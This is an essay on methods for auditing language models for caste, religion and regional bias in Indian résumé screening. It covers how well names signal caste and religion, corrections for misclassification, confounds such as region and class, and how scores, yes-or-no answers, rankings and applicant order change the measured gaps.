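Even voters in Bihar, where caste matters a great deal in elections, often misidentify a candidate's caste. A few days after the 2010 state election, a survey asked more than 2,000 of them for the jati of the candidate they had just voted for. Vaishnav (2013) reports in *Elections in India* that 29.2 percent got it wrong. The mistakes were usually small, such as taking a Brahmin for a Bhumihar, another upper caste, and nearly 90 percent placed the candidate in the right broad category. These voters had also seen a whole campaign, so they knew much more about the candidate than a surname.

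More educated voters were less likely to identify the candidate's jati correctly. If the same is true of recruiters, who are mostly well educated, many of them may have missed the signal in the field experiments. Vaishnav also describes a study at an Indian business school in which most students who tried to pass as members of another caste group succeeded.

Specialists do better but still disagree. O'Brochta and Parikh hired two people with experience of several parts of India to classify Delhi's 272 municipal councillors into six groups: Brahmin, other upper caste, OBC, SC, ST and other religion. The two coders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.695, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The final classification, which also used public records, matched an earlier one by other experts for 85.4 percent of councillors. Of the 39 councillors on whom the two classifications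 differed, 16 were OBC in one and upper caste in the other. The largest gap in the Delhi call-centre data was between these two groups, so names chosen to represent them need particular care.

### How well models read caste

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on language models. In each prompt, Dasanaike gave the model a name and a district and asked for the person's caste category (General, OBC, SC or ST). One set of names came from land records in Bihar that list the owner's jati, and the other came from elected village heads in Rajasthan whose category is officially recorded. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, each set had 300 names, 75 from each category, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

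| Model | Bihar, all four categories | Rajasthan, all four categories | Bihar, SC names only | Rajasthan, SC names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.3% | 57.7% | 93.3% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.0% | 39.0% | 72.0% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 58.7% | 39.7% | 56.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 51.7% | 27.3% | 49.3% | 5.3% |

All four models did much better in Bihar. Dasanaike's explanation is that many Bihar names include a well-known caste surname, such as Paswan, Chamar or Dusadh, while names in Rajasthan have fewer consistent markers. Gemini's difference of almost 18 points is too large to be chance. Each figure for SC names is based on only 75 names and could be off by around ten points.

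A high score in one category can be misleading. Qwen3.5-Plus correctly identified 97 percent of the ST village heads in Rajasthan, but only 3 to 5 percent of the people in the other categories. It evidently answered ST for almost everyone. GLM-5-Turbo similarly tended to answer General. An auditor therefore needs to know how often a model labels people SC when they are not, as well as how often it recognises people who are.

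Results for job applicants are probably closer to those for Rajasthan than to those for Bihar. Vahini and colleagues trained several classifiers on names from India's national engineering entrance examination, whose candidates resemble applicants for skilled jobs more than village landowners do. The classifiers only had to separate General candidates from everyone else. The best one was right 73 percent of the time from the name alone and just under 75 percent when it also had the state. Since a classifier trained on labelled names for this task still got about a quarter of them wrong, the names probably contain too little information for any model to do much better.

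Results look far stronger for members of parliament who hold seats reserved for SC or ST candidates, and who must therefore belong to the group in question. Dasanaike asked five models to sort the 131 members who won such seats in 2024. Gemini was right about 130 of them, or 99.2 percent. GPT-4o scored 94.7 percent, and the other three models scored between 80 and 83 percent.

This is probably weak evidence that a model can infer SC or ST status from a name. About 64 percent of these members are SC, so a model that always answered SC would score 64 percent. The prompt also gave each member's state, which is often enough to determine the answer. The reserved parliamentary seats in Punjab, Bihar and Uttar Pradesh are all for SC candidates, and those in Mizoram and Meghalaya are all for ST candidates. The prompt also identified the person as a member of parliament. Public sources on these politicians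 give their constituencies and how the seats are reserved, so a model could recall the person's status without inferring it from the name.

Dasanaike considers the same problem for American local officials. Leaving out the official's city lowered Gemini's accuracy at guessing race from 90.4 to 81.4 percent, while leaving out the county made only about a one-point difference for ordinary voters. The city could have helped the model identify the official from its training data. But Gemini's lead over the usual statistical method was smaller for officials than for voters, and recall should have made it larger. For American voters, Dasanaike could largely rule out recall, since accuracy held up for people who registered after the models' training and for invented names. A similar test with invented Indian names would show how much of the 99.2 percent comes from recall. Even then, the test would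 only separate SC from ST, which is easier than separating SC from General, the comparison most audits make.

### Religion and region

Names reveal religion much more reliably, at least for the two largest groups. In *It's All in the Name*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020) trained classifiers on short sequences of letters in names from a national survey of more than 115,000 rural households that had reported their religion. The table gives results for one of their best classifiers, using a single name. Precision is the share of names labelled with a religion that were labelled correctly, and recall is the share of that religion's names that the classifier found.

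| Religion | Names tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 14,540 | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Muslim | 1,570 | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Sikh | 551 | 65.4% | 83.5% |
| Christian | 421 | 81.3% | 63.9% |
| Buddhist | 73 | 89.1% | 67.1% |
| Jain | 52 | 56.4% | 42.3% |

Adding a parent's or spouse's name raised both Muslim figures to about 96 percent. The two researchers also labelled 20,000 names from rural Uttar Pradesh by hand as Muslim or non-Muslim. They worked independently, could see the relative's name, and agreed on 99.91 percent of the names.

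Muslim names in South Asia come mostly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and often contain the letters F, Q and Z. Hindu names come from Sanskrit or the Dravidian languages of the south, and more often contain P and V. Sikh, Jain and Buddhist names share most of these roots with Hindu names, and converts to Christianity often keep the name they had. An audit that compares Hindu and Muslim applicants can therefore rely on names, but one that includes Christians or Jains needs another signal of religion.

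People show the same pattern. Voters in Vaishnav's survey recognised Muslim candidates more easily than Hindu ones. Bhupatiraju and colleagues interviewed a dozen elderly residents of Patna, all of whom recognised the Muslim names. There is less direct evidence for language models. Gemini estimated each religion's share from a sample of India's electoral rolls, and its estimates were within 0.3 percentage points of the census on average. But errors about individuals can cancel out in these overall shares.

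Surnames also carry a fair amount of information about region. appeler's *instate* uses the 2017 electoral rolls to show how a surname is distributed across 31 states and territories. For surnames its model was not trained on, the correct state is among the top three guesses 85.3 percent of the time. The guesses are useful but coarse. For Sharma, they are Delhi, Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. The rolls also record where people live, which may not be where their families come from.

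A surname often indicates both caste and region. Patel points to Gujarat and Paswan to Bihar, so replacing one with the other changes the likely home state as well as the caste. If applicants named Paswan score lower, the model may be reacting to Bihar rather than to caste. An auditor can address this by taking both surnames from one state and giving all applicants the same home address. An audit of regional bias needs surnames of similar caste standing from different states, such as the Brahmin names Iyer, which is Tamil, and Mukherjee, which is Bengali.

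### How misreading shrinks a measured gap

When a model misses some of the signals, the audit understates how strongly it reacts to the ones it recognises. Suppose a model takes d points off the score of anyone it believes to be SC and treats everyone else alike. It reads a share p_SC of the SC surnames as SC, and also a share p_C of the control surnames. SC surnames then lose p_SC × d points on average, control surnames lose p_C × d, and the audit finds the difference:

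measured gap = d × (p_SC − p_C)

Suppose a model deducts 5 points whenever it classifies a surname as Scheduled Caste (SC), and it classifies 60 percent of SC surnames and 10 percent of control surnames that way. SC surnames then lose 3.0 points on average and control surnames lose 0.5, so the measured gap is 2.5 points, half of the actual penalty.

Dasanaike's results show how large this effect could be. The next table assumes that every model deducts the same 5 points from applicants it classifies as SC. It also assumes that no model misclassifies a control surname as SC, so the true gaps would be even smaller.

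| Model | Largest measurable gap, Bihar names | Largest measurable gap, Rajasthan names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 4.7 points | 2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3.6 points | 1.7 points |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 2.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.5 points | 0.3 points |

If Gemini and GLM-5-Turbo were equally prejudiced, an audit using Rajasthan names would still find a clear caste gap in Gemini and practically none in GLM-5-Turbo. Ranking models by their raw gaps therefore partly ranks how well they identify caste from Indian surnames. A newer model may show a larger gap than an older one simply because it does this better.

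The loss is much smaller for religion. If a language model read Muslim names as well as the classifier by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, it would recognise 93.3 percent of them and mistake about 0.5 percent of other names for Muslim ones. A 5-point penalty would then appear as 4.6 points. If the measured gaps for Muslim and SC names are similar, the actual penalty may therefore be larger for SC applicants than for Muslim applicants.

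An auditor who knows both shares can reverse the calculation:

d = measured gap / (p_SC − p_C)

A careful audit would report both the raw gap and the corrected figure. The raw gap estimates what happens to applicants with these surnames, including those whose caste the model doesn't identify. The corrected figure estimates how the model treats people it identifies as SC, which matters if other parts of a real application, such as an SC scholarship, would make their caste clear.

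The correction divides by the difference between the shares, so it magnifies any error when they are close together. If they differ by only 5 percentage points, a chance gap of 0.2 points in the score becomes an apparent penalty of 4 points. The correction also assumes that the surname affects the score only through caste. If the model reacts to something else in the name, such as social class or rarity, the correction wrongly counts that reaction as part of the caste penalty. A model may also be unsure whether a name is SC. The correction still works if the penalty grows in proportion to the probability that the model gives to SC, but it fails if the model penalises only names it is nearly certain are SC.

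### Checking the signal on the audited model

The auditor has to get the two shares from a signal check on the same model being tested. In separate conversations, the auditor gives the model each full name from the audit and asks which category the person most likely belongs to. The prompt should include whatever else the résumé reveals, such as the home state, since this can change the answer. It should also list the permitted answers, including "cannot tell", because a model that has to pick a caste will do so even for a name like Kumar, which people of many castes use.

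The check should use the same model version and settings as the audit. In Dasanaike's American tests, GPT-5.4 mini correctly identified the race of 73 percent of voters with reasoning off, but only 33 percent with reasoning set to high, because at the high setting it labeled nearly everyone white. Newer models were not always more accurate. GPT-6 Luna scored slightly below the much older GPT-4o in all four states tested.

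The prompt's wording also affects whether a model answers. When the prompt contained little more than the name and location, GPT-4o gave no usable answer for 1,842 of 2,000 voters. With a full prompt that listed the categories, it answered every time. A model that refuses to name someone's caste may still recognise it, so the auditor should try another wording before concluding that the name does not signal caste to the model.

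From the answers, the auditor can calculate p_SC and p_C, look at each surname separately and drop those the model does not recognise. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped two names for a similar reason. The auditor should set and apply the rule for dropping names before looking at any scores, to avoid keeping names that happen to produce a gap. The auditor can also ask about religion and home state in the same conversations, to check whether the SC and control surnames differ in these too. New combinations of first name and surname reduce the risk that the model associates a name with a real person.

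Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that names the right caste when asked may still ignore caste when it scores a résumé, where nothing draws attention to it. A model that cannot identify the caste under any reasonable wording of the question is unlikely to be reacting to it. Researchers can test for this by adding a third version of each résumé that states the applicant's category outright. If the score falls only in that version, the model reacts to caste but does not infer it from the surname.

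Human raters cannot replace this check because they misidentify different names than the model does. A panel in Patna would recognise many SC surnames that Qwen3.5-Plus misses, while a panel in Delhi would fail on Gujarati surnames that a model may have learned from its training text. A human panel could approve names from which the model infers nothing, or reject names that it classifies easily, and the auditor would not know which had happened. Raters are still useful for comparing a model with human employers, since their answers show how much a recruiter would have inferred from the names.

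## What else a name tells a model

A model that correctly infers caste from a surname may still be reacting to something else in the name. American researchers measured this problem in 2021 by asking about 4,000 people to rate 600 names made from common first names and surnames distinctive of one racial group. Respondents guessed lower incomes and less schooling for the Black and Hispanic names than for the white ones. They were also about 20 percentage points less likely to assume that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. An employer who rejects such an applicant could be reacting to race, class or presumed nationality, and researchers can't tell which from the callback gap alone.

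An auditor can use ratings like these to choose Black and white names that suggest the same income and schooling. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), an overview of how names are used in language-technology research, argues that the field often neglects such problems, but it covers only gender and race. South Asian names are harder to match because a single name can also suggest a religion, a home state and a mother tongue.

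### Several signals in one surname

An auditor who compares Iyer with Paswan to test for caste bias also varies region and language. Iyer is a well-known Brahmin name that suggests Tamil Nadu and Tamil, while Paswan is a well-known SC name that suggests Bihar and Hindi. Paswan may also bring to mind Ram Vilas Paswan, a Dalit politician who served in several national governments. If a model scores Iyer 5 points higher, the gap could be due to caste, region, language, the politician or something else.

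A third name helps. Jha is a Brahmin name from Bihar, so it shares a caste rank with Iyer and a home state with Paswan. Suppose the average scores are 76 for Iyer, 73 for Jha and 71 for Paswan:

Iyer − Paswan = (Iyer − Jha) + (Jha − Paswan) = 3 + 2 = 5

The 3-point difference is between two Brahmin names, so it probably reflects region or language. That leaves only 2 points for caste. Testing a Scheduled Caste surname from Tamil Nadu would show whether the caste gap is the same there, but few Tamils use a caste surname.

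Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, did try to fill all four cells. They collected 60 names covering every combination of upper or lower caste, North or South India, and male or female. Each of 50 interview transcripts from Indian students then went to GPT-4o eight times, once with a random name from each combination. Their regression was

score = α + β₁·gender + β₂·region + β₃·caste + transcript effect

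Because every transcript appeared with both castes in both regions, β₃ measures the caste gap with region held constant. Neither caste nor region had a significant effect. The equation assumes the same caste gap in the North and the South, which adding a region × caste term could test. The result also depends on whether GPT-4o recognised the southern lower-caste names.

Most audits draw their names from all over India, and individual pairs can then be hard to interpret. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, took surnames from the 2011 caste census and compared an SC/ST group with a control group. They found no significant overall difference, but afterwards picked out three pairs with very different scores on the same résumé:

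| SC/ST group | Control group | Scores out of 100 | What the surnames suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooja Nadar | Pooja Duraisamy | 55 and 78 | Nadar is a Tamil caste, officially a backward class, with many Christian members. Duraisamy is a Tamil given name. |
| Rahul Damor | Rahul Tiwari | 30 and 70 | Damor is a tribal name from Rajasthan and Gujarat. Tiwari is a Brahmin name from further east. |
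| Sneha Yadav | Sneha Jha | 78 and 55 | Yadav is a large OBC caste of northern India. Jha is Brahmin. |

Only Damor is clearly an SC/ST name, and that pair also differs in region. Nadar and Yadav are mainly OBC names, so those two pairs are weak evidence about SC or ST applicants. Since the researchers chose the pairs after seeing the scores, all three gaps could be due to chance. Fame doesn't explain the Nadar result, because Shiv Nadar founded HCL, one of India's largest technology companies, and the low score was for a technology job.

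First names also carry information. *Undignified names*, an ethnography of Dalit communities in Rajasthan, describes how upper-caste villagers shorten Dalits' given names into insulting forms. Revad Singh becomes Revada, and Ghaansi Ram becomes Ghaseeta, which suggests being dragged along the ground. Families use similar short forms affectionately for younger relatives, so the same ending can suggest low caste or youth. An activist in the study complained that government records also contain demeaning forms. An auditor who copies full names from a register could therefore unintentionally compare an insulting village form with a respectable urban name. Rotating one set of first names across all the Hindu surnames, as the Delhi hiring experiment did, avoids this. The names should also suit the applicant's age, since a name typical of a grandmother's generation looks odd on a recent graduate's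 résumé.

Rarity is harder to deal with. Common surnames appear in many contexts in a model's training data and rare ones in few, so the model may treat a rare name differently whatever its caste. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (2026) reports that when the researcher Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to draft an academic cover letter, it changed his surname to Sharma, an upper-caste name much more common in Indian academia. The article treats this as a sign of caste bias, but ChatGPT could also have replaced a rarer name with a more common one regardless of caste. One case cannot separate the two explanations, because upper-caste names are common in academic text partly as a result of caste.

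### Why caste and religion cannot be crossed

Names rarely let an auditor test every caste among both Hindus and Muslims. A Muslim first name with the surname Jha, for example, is very rare, and the model may react to the odd combination. Muslims in South Asia have ranked groups of their own. Syed suggests high status and descent from the Prophet, while Ansari suggests a community of weavers, which several states list as OBC. An auditor can compare these two names, but neither has an exact Hindu equivalent.

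Some names don't identify a person's religion. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Sameer, which some communities read as Hindu and others as Muslim.

Dalits also belong to several religions. *FairI Tales* (2025) notes that most Mahars, a Dalit caste of Maharashtra, followed their leader B. R. Ambedkar into Buddhism. A Mahar surname such as Kamble can therefore suggest Buddhism as well as caste, so comparing it with the Brahmin name Kulkarni may vary both. Indian law has recognised only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists as SC, so Dalit Christians and Muslims are Dalit by descent but not SC. Many have names that reveal their religion but not their caste, and an audit built on SC surnames mostly leaves them out.

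Several comparisons remain possible:

| Comparison | Example | What a gap can show |
|---|---|---|
| Two Hindu castes from one state | Jha and Paswan | Caste |
| Two Muslim groups from one state | Syed and Ansari | Status among Muslims |
| One surname, two religions | Rakesh Patel and Imran Patel | Mostly religion |
| Brahmins from two states | Iyer and Mukherjee | Region and language |

The Patel pair works because both Hindus and Muslims in Gujarat use the name. It is still imperfect, because a Hindu Patel probably belongs to a prosperous farming caste and a Muslim Patel does not.

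For other Muslim names, the auditor should report a separate gap for each Hindu group. If Muslim names average 70 points, upper-caste Hindu names 74 and SC names 71, the gap is 4 points with upper-caste Hindus but only 1 point with SC applicants. Quoting the 4 points as the penalty for being Muslim would treat upper-caste Hindus as representative of all Hindus.

### Is class a confound or part of caste?

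Researchers agree that an audit of caste should hold region constant. Class is more controversial, because SC surnames often suggest poverty and manual work.

One view is that class is a confound and the auditor should remove it. If a model marks down every name that sounds poor, a Brahmin with a poor-sounding name loses points too, and calling the result caste discrimination misdescribes the problem. An auditor who chooses humble SC names and fashionable upper-caste ones could also create a caste gap by accident. On this view, the auditor should have people or the model rate the income and schooling that each name suggests, then choose SC and upper-caste surnames with the same average ratings. This would exclude most names that refer to a low-status trade, such as Mochi.

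The opposing view is that class is part of what caste means. Caste tied families to occupations, and it still affects who owns land and who gets a good education. *Undignified names* treats caste this way, as an order that distributes money, political access and respect together. A reader who connects Mochi with leatherwork has understood the name correctly. Matching on class would remove part of the caste effect. It would also favour SC surnames that sound middle-class, which are often the ones readers are least likely to recognise as SC. Both would shrink the measured gap. On this view, the auditor should choose surnames in proportion to the number of SC people who have them, including those that suggest poverty.

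For an audit of decisions, the second view seems stronger. Both applicants in a matched pair have the same degree and work history. If a model scores Paswan lower because it infers from his caste that he is poor, that is statistical discrimination. He loses the interview whether caste lowers his score directly or through that inference.

This argument applies only to class that the model infers from caste. A rustic first name can belong to a poor person of any caste, so the auditor should still keep first names the same.

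Reporting results for both representative and class-matched surnames is useful. Suppose representative SC surnames score 4 points below upper-caste ones, and class-matched SC surnames score 1 point below. The 4-point gap estimates the average loss for SC applicants with recognisable surnames. The 1-point gap applies to those whose names suggest the same class as the upper-caste names, so quoting it alone would understate the harm to the others.

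### Ways to separate the signals

The simplest improvement is to use many surnames per group, all from one state, because this dilutes the peculiarities of single names. If Paswan lost 6 points purely because of the politician with that name, the average over 20 SC surnames would fall by only 6 / 20 = 0.3 points. Averaging does not remove the effect of anything that most of the SC surnames share, such as rarity or an association with poverty.

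Rare-name controls test whether a surname loses points because it is rare. The auditor adds upper-caste surnames that are about as uncommon in English text as the SC surnames, as the Chilean surname audit did with its own rare names. If the added surnames lose as many points as the SC surnames, rarity is enough to explain the loss. Census counts are a poor guide to this kind of rarity, because a surname that is common in Bihar can be rare in English text. The number of tokens the model splits a name into is a rough guide, since models usually split unfamiliar words into more tokens.

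Another option is to state the applicant's class, which leaves less for the model to infer. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sima AIunty*, using profiles from an Indian matrimonial website, where people routinely state their caste and income. They gave each of 200 profiles every combination of five caste labels and five income bands, and asked five models to rate the match from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a given caste. When GPT-5-nano rated how socially acceptable women would be as matches for a Brahmin man, it gave Brahmin women about 9.8 out of 10 and Dalit women about 6.5. Moving a woman from the highest income band to the lowest lowered her score by only about 0.3 points.

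A high income did not reduce the caste penalty either. Each step of distance between the two castes lowered men's social acceptance scores by 1.15 points in the highest income band and 0.98 in the lowest. Income mattered more for predicted marital stability, where being in the lowest band lowered men's scores by 1.11 points, nearly as much as two steps of caste distance. The prompt described the bride or groom as coming from a traditional family, which invites judgements about caste, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about hiring. But the design shows that an auditor can vary caste and class independently when the text states both.

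On a résumé, schooling is the most natural way to state class, but it can also reveal caste. An article in The India Forum gives the example of an applicant who went to a government-run school in a small town, whose father is a low-level government employee, and who took two years off after school. The article does not measure how well such details predict caste. In a matched pair, both applicants attended the same school, so the school alone cannot create a gap between them. But it can weaken the caste signal from the name if the model treats an expensive private school as evidence that an applicant named Paswan isn't SC.

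### Names compared with explicit labels

The auditor could avoid most of these problems by writing "I am Dalit" on the résumé. The label leaves no doubt about caste and suggests no particular state or language. But job applicants in the private sector rarely write this, and developers may have trained models to be careful when a prompt names a disadvantaged group.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) found some evidence of such caution. They gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas in which one of two options was better for a particular person. The prompt either stated that person's race and gender or gave a logic puzzle from which the model could work them out. Models decided against the person 4.4 percentage points more often with the puzzle, and the difference remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles.

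However, white people and men also did worse in the puzzle version. The labels seem to have made decisions more favourable to nearly everyone, which is different from closing a gap between groups. Solving a puzzle may also affect the decision that follows. Three models, including GPT-4o, moved in the opposite direction.

Stating a person's group in the text reduces models' bias less for caste than for other groups. Vedula and colleagues asked 11 models questions whose only correct answer was "unknown", and scored how often the models gave a stereotyped answer instead, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (complete agreement with the stereotype). Across eight open-weight models, the average score was 0.05 when the text stated the group and 0.31 when it only hinted at it, for example by mentioning the sacred thread that Brahmin men wear. The average for hints about caste was 0.60. Even when the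 text stated the caste, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.41.

The same experiment shows that a model can overcorrect for stereotypes. When the text named the part of the world a person came from and also made the right answer clear, Mistral-7B scored −0.64, meaning it mostly chose the answer that contradicted the stereotype. With hints, this overcorrection disappeared.

A very recognisable name may trigger the same trained caution as an explicit label. In one example from *ImplicitBBQ*, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer when the text used the word "Muslim" or the name Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day.

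Labels could also make bias worse. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit descriptions may trigger stereotypes more readily than names, because training text links such descriptions more directly to claims about the group. Whether labels increase or reduce bias probably depends on the model and the task. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Black and white names usually led to nearly the same average answers, while explicit labels often produced a gap. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users and others white users.

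Tonneau and colleagues also found that three different lists of names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation between Black and white names was just as high, so most of the change evidently came from adding a name to the prompt, whatever the name was. Agreement between two lists of SC surnames would likewise not prove that the model was reacting to caste.

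An auditor who adds a labelled version of each résumé to the signal check should report the score gap caused by the surname separately from the gap caused by the caste label. If only the surname lowers the score, the model's training to be cautious about stated caste may be hiding a caste penalty in the labelled version, or the model may be reacting to something else in the name. Rare-name controls can help tell which. A scholarship for SC students is a more realistic way to state caste than a label, since applicants do list scholarships. It also suggests good marks and a low family income, so the comparison résumé needs an equally competitive scholarship for poor students of any caste.

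## How scores, shortlists and rankings change the result

Even if a model reads a surname correctly and reacts only to caste, the gap an auditor finds depends on the kind of answer the auditor asks for. A model might take three points off every SC applicant's score and still recommend all of them for interview. The auditor would then find a caste gap by asking for scores, but not by asking for a yes or no.

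### What each response format can hide

| Response format | The model's answer | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Shortlist or reject | A penalty too small to push the applicant below the pass mark |
| Grade | A whole number from 1 to 5 | A penalty smaller than one step |
| Score | A number from 0 to 100 | Whether the gap would change anyone's chance of an interview |
| Rubric | Present, absent or unclear for each qualification | Bias in how the model weighs the qualifications together |
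| Pairwise choice | The stronger of two applicants, or a tie | How large the difference is, and whether the order of the two decided it |
| Ranking | An order for several applicants | How far apart the applicants are |

The effect of a penalty on a ranking depends on the other applicants' scores. Suppose four applicants would score 90, 80, 79 and 60 without a penalty. Taking two points off the applicant with 80 moves that person from second to third, but taking nine points off the applicant with 90 leaves the ranking unchanged.

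A forced choice, with no ties allowed, can exaggerate a difference. If a model scores a résumé 0.1 points higher under one name than under another, it may choose the first name every time it compares two résumés that are otherwise identical. An audit of its choices would then show a preference of 100 to 0. That larger figure is still the relevant one for an employer who has several equally good applicants and interviews only the top one.

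### Testing the formats with known differences in quality

Roy and colleagues, who ran the Bangalore audit of caste surnames, also tested the response formats by changing qualifications instead of names. For each of 14 Indian job descriptions in IT, law, hospital management, medicine and education, they had a language model write a baseline résumé with every required qualification and nothing more. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, in every combination. This gave 15 versions for each job, or 210 résumés. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged each résumé 20 times at a temperature of zero.

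The better résumé in each comparison is known in advance, so a useful format should show the difference. The next table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which removing three required qualifications lowered the model's average answer. The last column gives the score cutoff that best reproduces the model's yes-or-no answers.

| Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 | Matching cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
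| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 73 |

For a backend software engineer job, MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones. The model still shortlisted every version every time, because even 59.5 is above the cutoff of 53. A yes-or-no audit of this model and job could therefore have missed a caste penalty of 12 points, which is about as large as the drop for lacking the three required qualifications.

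The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of 0-to-100 scores in detecting differences. The researchers counted any fall in the average, however small. Random variation alone could lower a fine-grained score in up to half the jobs, but it produces no fall when a yes-or-no answer never changes. Still, a fall in 13 or 14 of the 14 jobs is far more than chance would produce.

Yes-or-no answers were even less sensitive to improvements. Adding three preferred qualifications raised the shortlisting rate in two jobs for MiniMax-M3, in four for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and in none for the other two models. This is partly because the baseline résumés already met every requirement, and the rate cannot rise for an applicant who is always shortlisted. An audit that uses only well-qualified applicants has the same weakness, because a name that helps cannot raise their rate any further and a name that hurts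 may not lower their chances enough to turn a yes into a no.

The cutoffs also show that scores from different models are not on the same scale. A score of 60 corresponds to a yes from MiniMax-M3 and a no from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Applying a cutoff to a model's scores also does not fully reproduce its yes-or-no answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best cutoff matched those answers with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on yes answers and on no answers) of only 78 percent. An auditor who measures a gap in scores and uses a cutoff to estimate lost interviews may therefore get a different result from one who asks the model for a yes or no.

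A qualification's effect on the score is a better scale for comparing models. For the same engineering job, removing the evidence of database skills lowered the score by about 8 points with MiniMax-M3 and 20 with GPT-OSS-120B. A surname gap of 4 points would equal half of that effect in MiniMax-M3 and a fifth of it in GPT-OSS-120B. This scale is also imperfect, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose by about 2 points when the evidence of automated testing was removed.

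Rubrics make a model's reasoning easier to check, but the entries can be wrong. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but the share of missing ones they detected ranged from 26 percent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a model credits applicants with skills they lack, an auditor can check whether it does so more often for some surnames than for others.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. When experts in these fields compared pairs of résumés, they agreed with the intended order in about 80 percent of 186 judgements, even though the forms highlighted the edited text.

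### The order of the applicants

Some researchers prefer comparisons to single scores because they consider relative judgements more consistent and closer to how people choose, according to *Fragile Preferences* (2025). However, the order in which options are presented affects comparisons but not single scores.

All four models in the Bangalore experiment chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The difference was 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, both models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but the format allowed ties, which may explain some of the cases where the stronger résumé wasn't chosen. In lists of four, the strongest applicant did best when listed last.

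By contrast, Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found that most models choosing between two CVs tended to pick the one listed first. The models also showed a gender gap when they compared two CVs, but only a negligible advantage for women when they rated each CV alone. Because the direction of the order effect varies, an auditor cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

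The usual solution is to present every pair in both orders and average the results:

preference for A = ½ × (share choosing A when A is first + share choosing A when A is second) − 50%

Suppose a model chooses name A 64 percent of the time when A comes first and 44 percent when A comes second. The average is 54 percent, 4 points above an even split, so the model prefers A by 4 points. An auditor who always listed A first would report a 14-point preference for A, and one who always listed A second would report a 6-point preference for B.

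Averaging results across orders hides any preference between names when order dominates the decision. If a model always picks the second applicant, for example, each name wins exactly half the time. The auditor should therefore report the order effect as well. For lists of four, rotating the names so that each appears once in each place balances position as swapping does for a pair, and needs only four orders instead of all 24.

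### Pass marks and the Heckman-Siegelman objection

A less obvious problem with yes-or-no outcomes is that a perfectly matched experiment can find discrimination where there is none, as the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out in 1993. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, adds that it can also hide discrimination that exists.

Their objection starts from the fact that a résumé leaves much out. An employer has to guess at qualities such as reliability, and may believe that these vary more in one group than in another, even if the two groups are equally good on average. If the employer calls everyone whose overall quality seems to exceed a pass mark, and perceived quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

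pass rate = 1 − Φ((pass mark − average) / spread)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and the spread is the standard deviation of perceived quality. The table compares two groups with the same average:

| Pass mark | Pass rate, spread 1 | Pass rate, spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit above the average | 16% | 25% |
| At the average | 50% | 50% |
| One unit below the average | 84% | 75% |

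With weak résumés, the pass mark is above the average, so an applicant needs unusually good hidden qualities to reach it. Such applicants are more common in the group with the wider spread, and that group gets more callbacks. With strong résumés, an applicant fails only if the hidden qualities are unusually bad. These applicants are also more common in the group with the wider spread, so that group now gets fewer callbacks. An experiment would therefore find a 9-point advantage for the group with the wider spread if it used only weak résumés, and for the other group if it used only strong ones. In both cases, the employer applies the same pass mark to everyone and thinks equally well of both groups on average.

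*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) shows how to correct for this if the study's résumés vary in quality. The method assumes that a qualification adds the same amount to perceived quality in both groups. A qualification then changes the pass rate less in the group with the wider spread of hidden qualities, because more of that group's outcome depends on them. The auditor can use this difference to estimate the two spreads.

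In the example, suppose the strong résumés are two units better than the weak ones:

1. Convert each pass rate to its position on the standard normal curve. The group with spread 1 goes from −1 to +1, and the other group from −0.67 to +0.67.
2. Compare the changes. The better résumé moves the first group by 2 and the other by 1.33, and 2 / 1.33 = 1.5, so the second group's spread is 1.5 times as wide.
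3. Multiply the second group's positions by 1.5. They become −1 and +1, the same as the first group's, so the employer does not discount either group.

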